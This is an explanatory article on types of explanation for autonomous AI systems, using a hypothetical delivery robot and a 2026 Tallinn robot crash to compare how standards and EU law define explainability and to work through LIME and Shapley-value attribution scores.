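# Types of explanation for AI systems: attribution, rule tracing, contrastive and conversational

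## What there is to explain in an autonomous system

Explainability is the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour, although standards and laws define the term in different ways. It is needed because much AI software learns from examples, so no person wrote down the steps that lead from its input to its output. Autonomous systems, which sense, decide and act without a person choosing each action, are harder to explain because they contain several programs of different kinds, and the reason for an odd action may lie in any of them.

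A hypothetical delivery robot comes to a road with a pedestrian crossing and a footbridge, turns away from the crossing and takes the footbridge. Its perception software scored "person on crossing" at 0.90, and under rule 1, a score above 0.80 means that the crossing is blocked. Its prediction software predicted a wait of 45 seconds, and under rule 2, the robot takes the footbridge if the crossing is blocked and the wait exceeds 30 seconds.

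A passer-by who watches this will probably wonder why the robot didn't just wait. An engineer who wrote the rules already knows them, but she wants to know what in the camera image raised the score to 0.90, and whether a coat hanging on a railing would do the same. If somebody trips over the robot on the bridge, an accident investigator will ask what the software registered and when, which version of the rules was running, and whether the log is complete.

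On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies drove onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked hard and hit it, and the jolt injured up to nine passengers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) relays Starship's technical explanation that darkness, a lit billboard and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals led the robot to misread the light. This doesn't settle whether the robot left the scene, which was the bus company's concern. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bus company official said leaving the scene of an accident without meeting the legal duties may be an offence. Starship responded with telemetry, the position and status data that a robot sends back to its operator. By Starship's reading,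 the robot ended up at a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot accidents that draws on press reports. An investigator would next want to know whether the robot's own software or a remote operator had moved it there.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, sort the people who receive explanations into regular users, expert users and outside parties such as regulators. They point out that a developer may learn a great deal from an explanation that a regular user finds useless. People also have different amounts of time, since an expert working on a legal question can study the system's inner workings at length, while a pedestrian has a few seconds. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence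 for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) lists five audiences that a working group of the engineering association IEEE identified while drafting a standard on transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public.

Some audiences should perhaps get less explanation. Rosenfeld and Richardson mention security systems, where an explanation written for the designer becomes dangerous if an attacker obtains it. Even a delivery robot could be exploited this way, since anyone who knew what raises the score above 0.80 could use a cardboard cut-out to send every robot on the street over the bridge.

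### The parts and what passes between them

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving machines as a chain of separate programs, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain for cars, and a pavement robot can have a similar one. The table adds a supervisor, a program that checks the others' work.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | In the delivery robot | Usually learned or written |
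|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images, laser distance readings and other sensor data | Objects, each with a type, a position and a speed | "Person on crossing", 0.90 | Learned |
| Prediction | Those objects and their recent movements | Where they will probably go, and when | A 45-second wait | Learned |
| Planning | Objects, forecasts, a map and a destination | A route, a manoeuvre and an exact path | Rules 1 and 2: take the footbridge | Written as rules in the classic design, increasingly learned |
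| Control | The planned path | Commands to motors, steering and brakes | Wheel speeds for the ramp | Written, as equations |
| Supervisor | The planned path and the state of the other parts | Permission or a stop | Lets the footbridge path through | Written limits, sometimes with a learned checker |

"Learned" means that engineers ran the program over many examples while a training procedure adjusted its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs were right. Perception is the clearest case, because it is very hard to write rules that pick out a pedestrian from raw pixels. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on American pavements, combines learned and rule-based parts as the invented robot does. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), by the company's head of safety, describes learned models for perception and a rule-based guardrail, grounded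 in physics, that keeps the robot within set limits. Human supervisors can also step in remotely. When a robot detects an impact, the system sends one of them the event with its context and reasoning, so the supervisors are another audience for explanations.

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into mission planning (the route), behaviour planning (what to do at this point on the route, given what others are doing) and motion planning (the exact path, free of collisions). Rule 2 involves both mission and behaviour planning, since it changes the route because of what somebody on the crossing is doing.

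Information is lost at each handover. Once rule 1 has turned the score into "blocked", scores of 0.81 and 0.99 have the same effect on everything downstream, and nobody looking only at the planner could tell a borderline score from a near-certain one. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a narrative review, makes a similar complaint about perception software that outputs a box and a label for each object and drops the rest of the scene. Kapse also gives the usual argument for the chain, that engineers can trace a fault to the part where it began. But the fault also affects later parts. If a traffic light is misread, the planner receives the misreading as fact and works correctly from a false premise.

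A supervisor catches only some of this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has one that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this checker as itself based on AI. People may therefore be able to read the limits without being able to see why the checker found that a path breaks one, so the supervisor needs explaining too. Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed monitors that are easier to read. Most of the ones for planning are decision trees, branching series of simple tests that rate how safe each possible action is. Many of them work only from the description of the scene that other parts of the system supply, so such a monitor would not have helped in Tallinn if the robot's perception system had already classified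 the light as green.

### Designs that blur the parts

Developers have been moving from the chain to end-to-end networks, single learned models that take in raw sensor data and output steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute this largely to the "long tail" of rare situations, for which engineers can spend years adding rules without covering them all. An early end-to-end network was ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989 that Kapse describes. It fed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a smaller laser image through 29 intermediate units to a steering direction. Recent systems operate at a much larger scale. In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with one network trained on driving data from its customers' cars.

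An end-to-end delivery robot might take the same footbridge on the same afternoon, but it would have no score of 0.90, rule 1 or forecast of 45 seconds to look up unless somebody had built the network to produce them. Its internal numbers may include equivalent quantities, but finding them is a research task. Waymo gives this opacity as a reason for not relying on a pure end-to-end system, and one of its vice-presidents told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems brings risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells the alternative, but Kuznietsov and colleagues also conclude that these networks are hard to interpret.

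Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in between, a model that engineers train end to end but that also produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and road features. These results make checking possible while the car drives. The components also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learned in training. An explanation that cites only the readable results could therefore leave out something that influenced the car's path.

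Agents built on a language model, a network trained to produce text, blur perception, prediction and planning in a different way. Engineers give the model a goal, a description or picture of the situation and a set of actions it can call on, and the model writes out what to do next. In the delivery robot, the model would receive the camera image and the delivery address and write "take the footbridge", and ordinary control software would then turn the wheels. Because the output is words, the model can also write a reason alongside the order, but that reason may or may not have influenced the choice. Waymo uses a model of this kind, which handles images as well as text, in a narrower role. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or go another way. Waymo found that, on its own, such a model is too slow for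 real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as the robot's choice of the footbridge this afternoon. A global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. Rules 1 and 2 are a global explanation of the detours, and they become a local one when somebody fills in 0.90 and 45 seconds. Kuznietsov and colleagues add an intermediate scope for groups of cases, which would suit a question such as why robots misjudge a particular junction after dark. According to Rhein-Zeitung, Starship said after the Tallinn crash that its robots had crossed that junction more than 4,000 times. That general record may well be good, but it doesn't explain why this crossing went wrong.

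It also matters whether people can read the model itself. The two rules are readable by design, but the network behind the 0.90 is not, so any explanation of it has to be post hoc, made by analysing the model after training. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that even a decision tree becomes impossible for a person to follow when it has thousands of rules. They also report that more accurate models are often harder to explain, though Kuznietsov and colleagues call this trade-off arguable. In the 84 publications they selected in 2023, Kuznietsov and colleagues found no end-to-end driving system that was readable by design.

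Post hoc explanations can lack faithfulness, which is how correctly an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Suppose the robot's operator tells the passer-by that it took the footbridge to keep the crossing free for pedestrians. People would accept this sensible reason, but it appears in neither rule. It is a justification, a reason sufficient for the decision whether or not the system used it. Dazeley and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in 2018. They list explanations that such a car might give, including that it did not recognise a person with a bicycle or that it took her to be giving way. Any of these would sound reasonable. But according to the preliminary findings they cite, the system had detected her six seconds before the impact and had determined 1.3 seconds before it that emergency braking was needed,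 but emergency braking was not enabled. An investigator who accepted a plausible explanation about recognition could have missed that the braking was disabled.

Explaining an action also differs from explaining a prediction. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) uses "data-driven" for explanations of what a model concluded from its input, such as an explanation of the 0.90. "Goal-driven" explanations account for behaviour by what the agent was trying to achieve and what it took to be true. For example, the robot took the footbridge because it had to deliver a parcel without a long wait and its software had recorded the crossing as blocked. If an agent stores its goals and beliefs explicitly, a program can produce this kind of explanation fairly easily by searching the log for the entries that led to the action. Purely reactive agents, which respond to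 each stimulus without a model of the world, have no such entries. People attribute goals anyway. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," the Tallinn official said. The qualification was careful, because fleeing requires an aim, which position data alone cannot establish.

Four types of explanation recur in research on these systems, and each suits some parts of the robot better than others. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output, so it might show that the patch of the image containing a pair of legs contributed most to the 0.90. A rule trace records the chain of rules and facts behind a decision. Here, 0.90 is above 0.80, so the crossing is blocked, and the expected wait of 45 seconds is more than 30, so the robot takes the footbridge. When the passer-by asks why the robot took the footbridge rather than waiting, a contrastive explanation gives only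 the fact that made the difference, which is that the expected wait was over 30 seconds. In a conversational explanation, she then asks why the expected wait was so long, and her question determines what the explanation covers next.

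## How standards and laws define explainability

Nearly all official definitions of explainability require that somebody comes to understand the system, but they differ on whether the explanation must also be true. For example, some would accept the operator's story that the delivery robot took the footbridge to keep the crossing free for pedestrians, while others would reject it as false. Neither of the robot's rules includes that aim, and if the predicted wait had been 20 seconds, the robot would have stayed at the kerb and then used the crossing.

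### Rationale and justification

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It defines explainability by whether "a given human audience" can comprehend the reasons for what a system does (ISO/IEC, 2025). People in the field and regulators had been using "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" for overlapping ideas. The specification uses one term for all of them and lists methods that companies can use to comply with rules, whichever term the rules use. The specification is voluntary guidance.

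Under this definition, anyone who calls the robot explainable has to say to whom, because a log that is enough for the engineer may be meaningless to the passer-by.

In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC uses "reasons" to cover both rationales and justifications. In that draft, a rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, while a justification only has to be sufficient for the decision. An explanation is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. The draft's definition of explainability went into the published text unchanged.

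The operator's story qualifies under this wording because it is a justification that anyone can understand. Being this permissive can be reasonable. A doctor who receives a diagnosis and its medical grounds from software can check those grounds against the patient and may not care whether the software relied on them. But the purposes the draft lists for explainability include identifying the causes of an incorrect decision and ensuring that a system decided for the right reasons, and a justification does neither. A buyer who wants those things should write "rationale" into the contract, because "explainability" alone doesn't guarantee one.

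The story would also fail on another of the draft's terms, behavioural accuracy, which is the match between the decisions an explanation leads people to expect and the decisions the system makes. The story leads people to expect the footbridge whenever someone is on the crossing, so they would be wrong every time the system waited briefly instead. But an explanation can score perfectly on behavioural accuracy and still misdescribe the process. If engineers replaced the two rules with a network that had learned to imitate them exactly, people could still use an explanation citing the rules to predict every detour, even though the network might contain nothing that resembles them.

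### Accuracy as a separate condition

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the truth of an explanation a separate condition. Their principles apply to systems that are intended or required to be explainable, and they accept that some systems may not need to be.

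| Principle | What it requires | The operator's story |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, of any quality | Passes |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | Passes |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process | Fails |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions that its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough of its output | Doesn't apply, since this concerns the robot's conduct |

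An explanation can be accurate even when the decision it explains was wrong. If Starship's account of the Tallinn crash is right, "the robot misread the light" accurately explains why the robot did something it should not have done.

Accuracy doesn't require much detail either. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding technically to a colleague and simply to friends. In the robot's case, "the crossing was blocked and the wait would have been too long" is accurate even though it leaves out the score and both thresholds. It is less clear how much an explanation can leave out before it misleads. "The crossing was blocked" is also true, but anyone who relied on it would mispredict what the robot does when the wait is short, as they would with the operator's story.

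The accuracy principle also has a loophole, because an explanation can meet it by reflecting the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process, and the report counts documentation and information about data as part of the process. An operator could therefore meet the principle by handing every passer-by an accurate leaflet about how the robots work in general, without ever explaining this detour.

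Knowledge limits probably belong in a definition of explainability because an explanation can describe, clearly and accurately, how a system reached an answer that it was never fit to give. In the report's example, a program for classifying birds is given a picture of an apple and should reply that it can't find a bird. A robot that met the principle would detect that it couldn't reliably read a traffic light beside a lit billboard, and would stay on the pavement.

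### Principles, levels and types

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of the system's purpose. The operator's story represents no mechanism, so it does not meet this definition of explainability. The definition does not mention the audience, which is central to the ISO and IEC definition.

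In its 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission, an expert group wanted people to be able to understand and trace a system's decisions. This also rules out the story, because no trace leads from the camera image to a considerate wish. The group extended explainability to include the human decisions around a system, so the passer-by could ask why somebody set the limit at 30 seconds, which she could not learn from any analysis of the software.

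The OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call for explanations that should let people affected by a system understand its output and let those adversely affected challenge it. The revised text asks for plain information about the factors, processes or logic that led to the output, where feasible and useful. The phrase "led to" rules out an operator's account that doesn't describe what produced the output, but "where feasible" lets the maker of an opaque network argue that nothing better is available.

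IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, came from the working group that identified the five audiences Dazeley and colleagues list. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the recipient, so the operator's story would fail the honesty requirement if the operator knew the rules. The standard sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for each audience. For users, level 1 is roughly a good manual, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to their needs. For accident investigators, the levels depend on what the system records.

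Levels like these are fairly easy to check. For example, a tester can see whether a robot has a button that produces an explanation of its last action. Checking whether the explanation is true takes a different kind of test, which a company that advertises "level 3" may not have done.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sorted explanations by subject in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The six types are rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale type concerns how a system reached its output. Someone who trips over a robot on a footbridge may care more about responsibility, which covers who runs the robot and whom to contact about it.

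### The right to an explanation in EU law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided this information, and the court that had to enforce the finding asked the EU's highest court what the company must do in practice.

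The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that uses automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

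"Actually applied" is a stricter standard than the one in the ISO/IEC draft, since a justification that played no part in the assessment would not meet it. A statement about how different data would have changed the result also has a practical advantage, because an outsider with access to the system can check it by entering that data. For the delivery robot, such a statement would be that it would have waited if the predicted wait had been 30 seconds or less. But this covers one change and leaves out the rest of the process, so it can't always be a complete answer, and the court said only that such a statement could be appropriate.

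Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. National law cannot make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake. The customer may therefore receive less information than the authority or court, but the company cannot make that decision alone.

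The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. They also include systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. Three of the Act's articles matter most for explanations.

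| Article | Whom it serves | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers, the organisations that use a system | Enough transparency for them to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The ability to interpret its output correctly, resist over-reliance, override it and stop it | The same dates |
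| 86 | People affected by a decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

A false explanation would breach some of the three more clearly than others. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to be correct and to describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not separately require the explanations themselves to be true, although a deployer could hardly interpret an output properly with a false one.

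Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, is more demanding because overseers must be able "to correctly interpret" the output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A remote supervisor who believed the operator's story would expect the robot to avoid every busy crossing, and she would be surprised the first time it used one with a short wait. The article softens the duty by applying it "as appropriate and proportionate".

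Article 86, in the European Commission's text, is the only one of these articles that gives a right to the person affected by a decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could arguably comply by explaining that the loan officer relied mostly on a risk score and that the score was high, without saying what raised it.

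BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of European consumer organisations, takes a broader view. The Court of Justice interpreted the word "meaningful" in C-203/22, and Article 86 uses the same word. BEUC argues that an explanation must therefore tell people enough to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. This is reasonable, since a right to complain is of little use to somebody who can't tell what went wrong. But BEUC is a lobby group, and the judgment concerned the GDPR rather than Article 86. BEUC also notes that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide the explanation. Article 86 may be most useful when a person makes the final decision after seeing a score, because those cases are harder to bring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

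Article 86 gives the passer-by no right to an explanation, because the robot's detour isn't a decision about her and a pavement robot doesn't obviously fall under any of the uses in Annex III. Even a system that controlled the traffic lights at the crossing would probably be exempt. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, explains that the right excludes high-risk systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic or in supplying energy and water.

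### Which of these duties apply now

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the dates in the table. With one small exception, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't in the amended timetable, so it kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. An unofficial copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, still gives that date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only Chapter III's high-risk rules as moving to 2027 and 2028.

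People already have a formal right to an explanation, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. Article 86 applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, don't apply until December 2027. One could argue that the list already exists and that Article 86 refers to the list.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system came onto the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Taken literally, this exempts every Annex III system in use today from the whole Act, including Article 86, except for the ban on prohibited practices. The amended articles don't resolve the conflict. A court might well reject a reading that leaves a right in force with nobody to claim it from, but a rejected job applicant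 who wants an explanation this year would be wise to try the GDPR first.

Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its maker substantially alters it. She said this in April, before the regulation passed, and the final text kept the exemption. The European Union also specified that selling a single unit before the date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

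Delivery robots will probably count as machinery, which is regulated differently. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The new requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

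Much will depend on what counts as a safety component, a term the European Union narrowed to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency are excluded. The robot's perception software would probably qualify because it keeps the robot from driving into people. The software that predicts the wait might not, since it mainly saves time. If regulators treated the two as separate systems, the law could require transparency about the 0.90 but not the predicted wait of 45 seconds, even though the detour depended on both.

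### From definitions to requirements that can be tested

A common complaint is that nobody can measure whether a system meets any of these definitions. Writing for NIST, a measurement institute, Phillips and colleagues conceded in 2021 that metrics for the accuracy of explanations were still being developed, although established metrics existed for the accuracy of decisions. They said that work on measuring meaningfulness was also ongoing, because a test has to suit different audiences.

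*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same difficulty in law, where traditional compliance tests can't easily address the requirements of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A tester can press a robot's stop button to see whether it stops, but inspecting the product won't reveal whether supervisors remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa face the problem too, because they already require some human involvement in automated decisions, though in less specific terms. EU legislators required systems to be "sufficiently transparent" before anybody had settled how much transparency that meant, and the EU later postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late.

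In the software engineering paper *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed treating explainability like any other quality that a customer can specify, such as speed. They argue that a usable requirement has to state what needs explaining, in which respect, to which group of people and in what context. The Commission could put this approach into law through the machinery requirements it now has to write. BEUC's more procedural proposals from January 2026 would require deployers to give explanations without waiting for a request, and to justify any refusal within a short, fixed time. An authority could easily check whether deployers did both, but a prompt explanation could still be false.

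For the robot, a requirement in this style might be that any passer-by who asks about a detour gets a one-sentence answer stating the condition without which the robot would have waited. The ISO/IEC draft includes a term that is useful for testing this requirement, simulatability, which means people's ability to work out the system's output in their heads from the information they receive. Testers could give the explanation to a group of passers-by, describe some new situations, including a blocked crossing with a 20-second wait, and ask what the robot will do in each. People who had heard the operator's story would give the wrong answer for the blocked crossing.

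Testers could also compare the explanation with the log, which records the rules that led to the detour. They could check the wait and the two thresholds this way because engineers wrote those rules down. But the network that produced the 0.90 score keeps no record of reasons, so testers would have to judge any explanation of that score indirectly.

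## Feature attribution: how the scores are calculated

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. The inputs, or features, can be pixels, image patches, words or table columns. Attribution can help to explain the robot's 0.90 for "person on crossing", but not the whole detour.

Suppose for simplicity that the robot's perception network uses only three inputs: the shape of an object (S), its distance (D) and its movement (M). An engineer takes the scene with the pedestrian, replaces some of these inputs with their values from the empty crossing, and runs the network again. She does this for all eight combinations and gets a score for each.

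| Inputs kept from the real scene | None | S | D | M | S and D | S and M | D and M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

She can now answer her question about the coat on the railing. Even if the coat has a person's shape and hangs at the right distance, it would score about 0.50 because it doesn't move, and rule 1 would leave the crossing open. The score passes 0.80 only when all three inputs are present. Twenty inputs would have more than a million combinations, too many to read, and an attribution method reduces them to one number per input.

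### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME builds a surrogate model, which approximates the complex model and is simple enough for people to read. The surrogate only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one being explained. The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
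2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. In an image, LIME greys out the removed patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the recorded outputs, with a limit on how many parts it may use. The coefficient of each part is its score.

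In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the complex model, $x$ the original input and $z$ an altered copy. The list $z'$ uses ones and zeros to mark which parts of the original the copy keeps. $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall as copies become less like the original.

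The engineer can fit such a model to her eight scores. If she halves the weight for each input removed, she gets 0.511 for shape, 0.211 for distance and 0.244 for movement. With equal weights, shape gets 0.425, and distance and movement tie at 0.175. Whether movement outranks distance therefore depends on a setting she picks. The fit is also imperfect. The surrogate with halved weights gives the real scene 0.83, and the one with equal weights gives it 0.75, which is below the threshold in rule 1, so it would classify the blocked crossing as clear.

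LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Most of the computing time goes to running the model on all the copies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction by Inception, a large image network, took around ten minutes.

The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so removing patches can't reveal its influence. The same could happen with the robot in Tallinn if its network kept the image in its original form. Greying out patches might expose the influence of the lit billboard but miss that of the darkness, which Starship also blamed, because it covered the whole scene.

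### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. For the robot, the players are the three inputs and the result is the rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.90. The calculation starts from the empty crossing, restores the real inputs one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the score. Shape's credit is 0.20 if it is restored first and 0.70 if it is restored last. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each input's credit over every possible order.

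| Order of arrival | Shape | Distance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, D, M | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| S, M, D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D, S, M | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| D, M, S | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| M, S, D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| M, D, S | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

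$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $T$ is any group of them without input $i$, and $v(T)$ is the score when only the inputs in $T$ are in place. The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs in $T$, and no others, come before $i$. For the input "shape", the sum is ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.50 + ⅓ × 0.70 = 0.433.

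Movement and distance both receive 0.183, even though movement alone leaves the score at 0.10. Movement contributes only in combination with shape, adding 0.30 once shape is in place and 0.40 once shape and distance both are. Distance adds something in every order, but usually less. In the table, movement always adds 0, 0.30 or 0.40 to a score, never 0.183. Removing movement from the real scene lowers the score by 0.40, while removing distance lowers it by 0.30, so an engineer who wants to know what would have unblocked the crossing shouldn't treat the two as equal.

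The case for this average, the Shapley value, is that no other way of sharing out a result has all four properties listed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). The shares add up to the total, an input that changes nothing in any combination gets zero, inputs with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and if two results are added together, each input's shares add up as well. These properties don't determine what should stand in for a missing input, so they don't help fill in the table of eight scores from which the shares are calculated.

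Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into a widely used set of tools called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction when none of the inputs are known, and accounts for the difference between that and the actual prediction. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses the right weights. A copy that keeps $k$ of $n$ parts gets the weight

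$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when a copy keeps everything or nothing, which forces the simple model to match the real one exactly in those two cases, so it gives the real scene its actual score of 0.90. With three inputs, the other six versions of the scene each get a weight of ⅓, and the fit gives exactly 0.433, 0.183 and 0.183. This method, KernelSHAP, needs only the model's outputs, as LIME does, but it replaces LIME's adjustable weights with ones that follow from the properties.

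The amount of computation grows quickly because every extra input doubles the number of combinations. Some models allow shortcuts. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that the work can stay manageable as inputs are added for single decision trees and for groups of trees that predict a number. This holds if a missing input takes a fixed value or one drawn independently of the remaining inputs. They also proved that for neural networks, even the simplest version of the calculation is hard in general.

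Calculating exact scores is hard in general, but it is possible for some networks. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) found that software that tries every combination of inputs ran out of memory beyond about a million combinations. Their method groups combinations and calculates upper and lower limits for each group, splitting groups until the limits meet. It calculated exact values for a network trained on a table with 25 inputs, which has about 33 million combinations. It also handled an image of a handwritten digit in 64 patches, which has more than 10<sup>19</sup> combinations, in 34 seconds. This was possible because the network's output stayed constant across many of the combinations. A perception network that processes street scenes is far larger, so engineers will mostly have to estimate the scores.

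Most estimators run the model on a sample of combinations, fit a simpler function to the results and calculate the Shapley values of that function. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), KernelSHAP reaches the true values as the sample approaches the full set of combinations, but some estimators that fit other functions may stay wrong no matter how many runs they use. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes ways to choose the sample. One is to test each combination together with its opposite, such as a run with only shape in place and a run with only distance and movement. Small samples matter because calls to a large model can cost money, so *ShaplEIG* (2026) tests estimators with at most 512 evaluations.

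### Integrated gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. Engineers who have access to the model's internals can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so standard software calculates them for all inputs at once.

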